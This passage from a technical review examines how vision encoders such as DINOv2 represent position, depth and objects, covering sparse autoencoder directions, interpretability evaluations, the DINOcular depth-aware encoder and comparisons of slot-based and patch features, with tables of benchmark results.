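Three of the 32,000 directions are active across the whole dataset, and they mark patches on the left, on the right and at the bottom of the picture. Fel and colleagues also trained a linear classifier at each layer to identify which of the 256 patch locations a vector came from. The classifiers were almost perfect in the early layers and remained accurate up to layer 8, after which accuracy fell sharply. Their weights spread over many dimensions in the early layers but lay close to a plane by the last ones. Averaging the features at each location over a million pictures gave the same result. In the last layers, the network seems to have replaced a separate label for each patch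 with something like x and y coordinates.

This is compatible with the probe score of 0.86 that Pawlowsky and colleagues obtained from the output of a smaller DINOv2. Rough coordinates are enough to score high on x and y, but not to tell a patch from its neighbour. A plane that runs diagonally through all the output channels would also explain why deleting the four worst channels hardly lowered that score.

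"Two-dimensional" may be only approximate, though, because Fel and colleagues measure dimension by stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. A matrix with two singular values of 10 and a hundred of 1 has a stable rank of only 3, so weak traces of position could remain in many other directions. The classifier could also infer location from the content of ImageNet photographs, a problem that Pawlowsky and colleagues avoided with their microscope images.

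#### Activity in the wrong place

Some directions are active far from the thing they depend on. For several animal classes, one of the three most important directions was active everywhere in the picture except on the animal. Fel and colleagues masked random parts of the picture thousands of times and found that covering the animal had the largest effect. A heatmap of such a direction would suggest that a classifier recognises rabbits by the grass around them, when the evidence comes from the rabbit.

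#### Why single directions may be the wrong unit

Sparse autoencoders are based on the assumption that concepts are directions, nearly at right angles to one another, and that only a few are active in each patch. Fel and colleagues doubt this because the directions they learned cluster more than random ones do, some pairs are almost opposite (such as those for white and black shirts), and the directions for position are active everywhere.

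They propose instead that a patch's features are a sum of several weighted averages. One average might place the patch among animals, close to "rabbit", another among locations and a third between foreground and background. Attention can produce this structure because each head outputs a weighted average of its value vectors, and the layer adds up the outputs of all its heads. For example, if a head's value vectors are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, its output is (1, 1). No choice of attention weights can move the output outside the triangle formed by those three points.

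Fel and colleagues tested the proposal in three ways:

- They moved in a straight line from one patch's features to another's and quickly left the region where real features lie. Paths through neighbouring real features stayed close to it.
- They rebuilt the patches of a picture as weighted averages of about ten points and matched the sparse autoencoder's error.
- They found that these points tend to be active in groups, as the proposal predicts.

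They call this evidence preliminary. The second test is weaker than it looks because the ten points are specific to each picture, while the sparse autoencoder has to use one dictionary for all the pictures.

If Fel and colleagues are right, editing has a natural limit. Pushing features towards "rabbit" works until they reach the rabbit point, and pushing further produces features that no picture would give. The features alone are also not enough to recover the parts of the sum. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of two triangles, one upside down, and also the sum of three line segments. Features that fill a hexagon could therefore come from two choices, each among three options, or from three sliding scales. As with the diagonal code, several sets of factors explain the same data. Fel and colleagues suggest that attention weights and earlier layers could help identify the right parts.

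### Whether people can interpret the directions

Two evaluations from 2026 tested sparse autoencoders on vision models more directly. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted a score used for language models. A captioning model describes each cell of a 4 by 4 grid over a picture. A language model receives the captions from five pictures, along with a direction's activation in each cell, and guesses the concept that the direction represents. It then uses that guess to predict the activations in ten other pictures. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

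The 27 sparse autoencoders covered three designs, three encoders and three datasets. Their reconstructions accounted for 89% to 99% of the variance, but their average scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. For DINOv2, the scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.43, depending mostly on the design. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the directions are readable. Shuffling the captions reduced the score to about zero, so the score depends on what the cells show.

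In a small study, people did the same task for two directions, "branches" and "water". Their scores averaged 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. Across 14 pictures, human and model scores had a correlation of 0.62. The 95% confidence interval, from 0.13 to 0.87, is too wide to establish how well the automatic score can substitute for human judgement.

Low scores may also come from the captions. The captioning model was given each cell as a close-up and told to describe textures, shapes and colours. A direction that perfectly encoded "left" or "far away" would probably score badly, so we can learn little about position or depth from this method.

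Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared directions with labels people had already given to photographs, such as the colour of a bird's belly. For each label, they looked for up to three directions that together were active on the pictures with that label. They then used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In 2,933 pairs it changed one attribute of a bird, and in 2,534 it removed an object from a scene.

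The matching directions should switch on when their attribute appears and off when it disappears. If they switch on in 40% of pairs that add the attribute and off in 30% of pairs that remove it, the score is 0.7 out of a possible 2. Untrained sparse autoencoders scored close to zero on this test. The monosemanticity score, a popular measure of how similar a direction's top pictures are, hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

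All the designs matched the labels much less well than supervised linear probes on the same features, which means that much of the information in the encoder does not appear as readable directions. Larger dictionaries did not reliably help. With one common design on the bird photographs, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 directions, but the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. A direction can therefore be active on the right birds because it responds to something that usually accompanies the attribute. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. They tested at most 4,096 directions, on features of whole pictures, so their result is a reason for caution about the 32,000 directions in DINOv2 but not direct evidence about them.

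### How much geometry a frozen encoder contains

Image position is easy to find in DINO features, but three-dimensional structure is harder to find. The Probe3D tests check whether an encoder gives the same point on an object similar features from two viewpoints. *DINOCULAR* (Almukhamedov, Azirar and Blum, 2026) applies these tests to several frozen encoders and to its own model, which takes depth as an input.

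In their model, the rotary encoding of a patch depends on its average depth as well as its row and column, so attention can use the distance between two patches in space. A small extra layer adds the fine shape within each patch. Training combines the DINOv2 objectives with a loss that makes the features of patches showing the same point in two views more alike than those of other patches. At first the features relied too heavily on depth, but randomly withholding the fine-shape input during training reduced this.

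The table shows the percentage of points matched correctly, except in the last column, which shows the error of a linear depth probe on indoor scenes. NAVI contains single objects and ScanNet contains rooms. The angles are the differences between viewpoints.

| Encoder | Training pictures | NAVI, 0–30° | NAVI, 90–120° | ScanNet, 60–180° | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, base | 142 million | 92.3 | 32.0 | 11.2 | 0.39 m |
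| DINOv3, base | 1,689 million | 96.3 | 25.4 | 15.7 | 0.38 m |
| DINOcular, small, colour only | 3.9 million | 81.2 | 23.4 | 11.9 | 0.72 m |
| DINOcular, small | 3.9 million | 89.1 | 25.3 | 16.5 | 0.24 m |

The large encoders match points well between similar views and badly between very different ones. They can estimate distance from one picture, but their description of a point changes as the camera moves around it. Depth input helps in rooms, where a small DINOcular beats a base-size DINOv3 trained on over 400 times as many pictures. DINOv2 remains ahead on single objects when the viewing angle changes widely.

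The low depth error is less impressive because the model receives depth as input, so the probe only has to read it back. The term "self-supervised" also needs qualifying, because most training pictures had no measured depth and Almukhamedov and colleagues generated it with another network, MapAnything. The features are also less useful for recognising what things are. The larger DINOcular scored 47.5 on labelling the pixels of indoor scenes, compared with 56.0 for DINOv2 and 60.8 for DINOv3, though much of that gap may come from differences in the amount of training data.

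Neither kind of encoder seems to keep depth in one removable place. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, shifted each picture by one patch to sort the directions of sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP. Local directions stayed active on the same content after the shift, while global ones became active elsewhere. In one version of CLIP, removing the local directions (85% of the dictionary) cut the score for labelling pixels from 26.7 to 13.9, but a new depth probe trained on what remained had an error only 11% higher. Some of the surviving depth information may have come from the whole-picture vector, which the probe also received, or from the part of the features that the sparse autoencoder could not reconstruct. Removing the global directions slightly improved the depth estimates.

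### Slots compared with ungrouped features

Grouping patches into objects might make a general encoder more useful as well as easier to inspect. Dev, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in the Slots* by connecting either slots or all the patch features to pretrained language models. They fine-tuned each combination in the same way, then asked it questions about photographs. The table gives results for the language model Vicuna-7B with DINOv2 features. MME covers general perception, POPE tests whether the model can tell if an object is present, CV-Bench includes spatial relations, GQA requires several steps of reasoning, and RefCOCO requires the model to locate an object from a description.

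| Visual input | MME | POPE | CV-Bench | GQA | RefCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patches | 1,661 | 86.8 | 59.2 | 63.1 | 67.4 |
| DINOSAUR slots | 1,510 | 82.6 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 35.5 |
| FT-DINO slots | 1,437 | 82.3 | 54.7 | 56.5 | 45.1 |
| GLASS slots | 1,654 | 82.4 | 57.4 | 56.8 | 39.7 |

Slots do worst on locating objects, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to read positions from them. DINOSAUR and GLASS slots both beat the patches on CV-Bench with the smallest language model Dev and colleagues used, although they write that slots underperform across all settings.

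Seven slots might be too few, so they also ran FT-DINO with 64 and 144 slots. As a further control, they kept each slot's mask but replaced its vector with the average of the DINOv2 features under the mask. The last two columns show how well linear probes predict an object's category and horizontal position. A perfect score for position is 1.

| Model and vector | MME | POPE | Category | Position |
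|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR, 7 slots | 1,510 | 82.6 | 62.8% | 0.50 |
| DINOSAUR, 7 averages | 1,537 | 82.4 | 62.8% | 0.50 |
| FT-DINO, 7 slots | 1,436 | 82.3 | 49.1% | 0.44 |
| FT-DINO, 7 averages | 1,614 | 83.0 | 61.2% | 0.50 |
| FT-DINO, 144 slots | 1,453 | 83.2 | 68.9% | 0.66 |
| FT-DINO, 144 averages | 1,600 | 84.1 | 77.7% | 0.72 |

For FT-DINO, averaging beats the learned slots on every measure here, so the slot encoder loses information that averaging within its own masks could have preserved. For DINOSAUR the two are nearly equal, so slots do not always lose this information. On POPE, even 144 averages score lower than the full set of patches (84.1 against 86.8), and the compression or the masks must account for the difference.

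Dev and colleagues also report that ungrouped features separate objects better than slots do, except for FT-DINO on large objects. The comparison is uneven because they tested the ungrouped features with a probe trained on labelled objects, while the slots had no labels.

*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) tests question answering on synthetic scenes containing unfamiliar combinations of properties. Slots built on DINOv2 and SigLIP2 beat the encoders' ungrouped features on the harder combinations. Slots also generally did better when training data was scarce or uniform, or when the network answering the questions had little computing power. With large, varied data and a bigger network, the ungrouped features matched the slots on the easier combinations and sometimes beat them.

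The two studies are compatible. A pretrained language model with billions of weights can group patches without slots, and slots group patches worst in photographs. A small controller trained on a few hundred demonstrations is less able to learn the grouping, so slots may still help it.

### The two routes compared

The designer of a factorised code knows where to look for each factor. With a general encoder, someone has to supply labels for a probe or inspect directions one by one, and a single property may need several directions. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 directions per bird attribute, half the attributes used five or fewer, but a few used more than ten. Even in a factorised code, a factor can also appear outside the part reserved for it. In iSEE, for example, a probe could still read position from the appearance stream.

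Factorised codes have a clearer advantage in editing. Their decoders turn an edited code into a picture, so researchers can measure the result. GeoCo-SAVi's resizing, for example, was nearly exact on simple scenes. DINOv2 has no such decoder. Adding a multiple t of a direction d to its features changes the prediction of a linear probe with weights w by t(w·d), but this holds for any direction, even a meaningless one. Klotz and colleagues changed pictures and observed how the features changed along the directions, but left editing along those directions to future work. With the slot arithmetic that Gandhi and colleagues studied before building LinSlot, researchers also find directions after training, but they have a decoder to show the effect of editing along them.

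General encoders are far ahead of factorised ones on natural images. Fel and colleagues used ordinary photographs throughout, while the best measurements of factorised codes come from rendered scenes. In real driving video, iSEE returned cars to their original slots after fewer than half of the occlusions.

Reading a general encoder also does not reduce its performance, because it does not change the encoder. Performance can drop only if the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original features, which for the 32,000 directions would lose up to 12% of the variance. A large language model performs considerably worse on photographs when it uses slots. But none of the four slot models that Dev and colleagues tested has a separate variable for position or depth, so their results do not show how such variables would affect performance, or whether an explicit position would recover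 some of the loss on RefCOCO.

Pairs of rendered pictures that differ in only one factor would allow a fairer comparison. A researcher could move one object by ten pixels or half a metre and measure how closely a named variable and a probe on DINOv2 each follow the change. The researcher could then change only the object's colour and measure how much each reading shifts.
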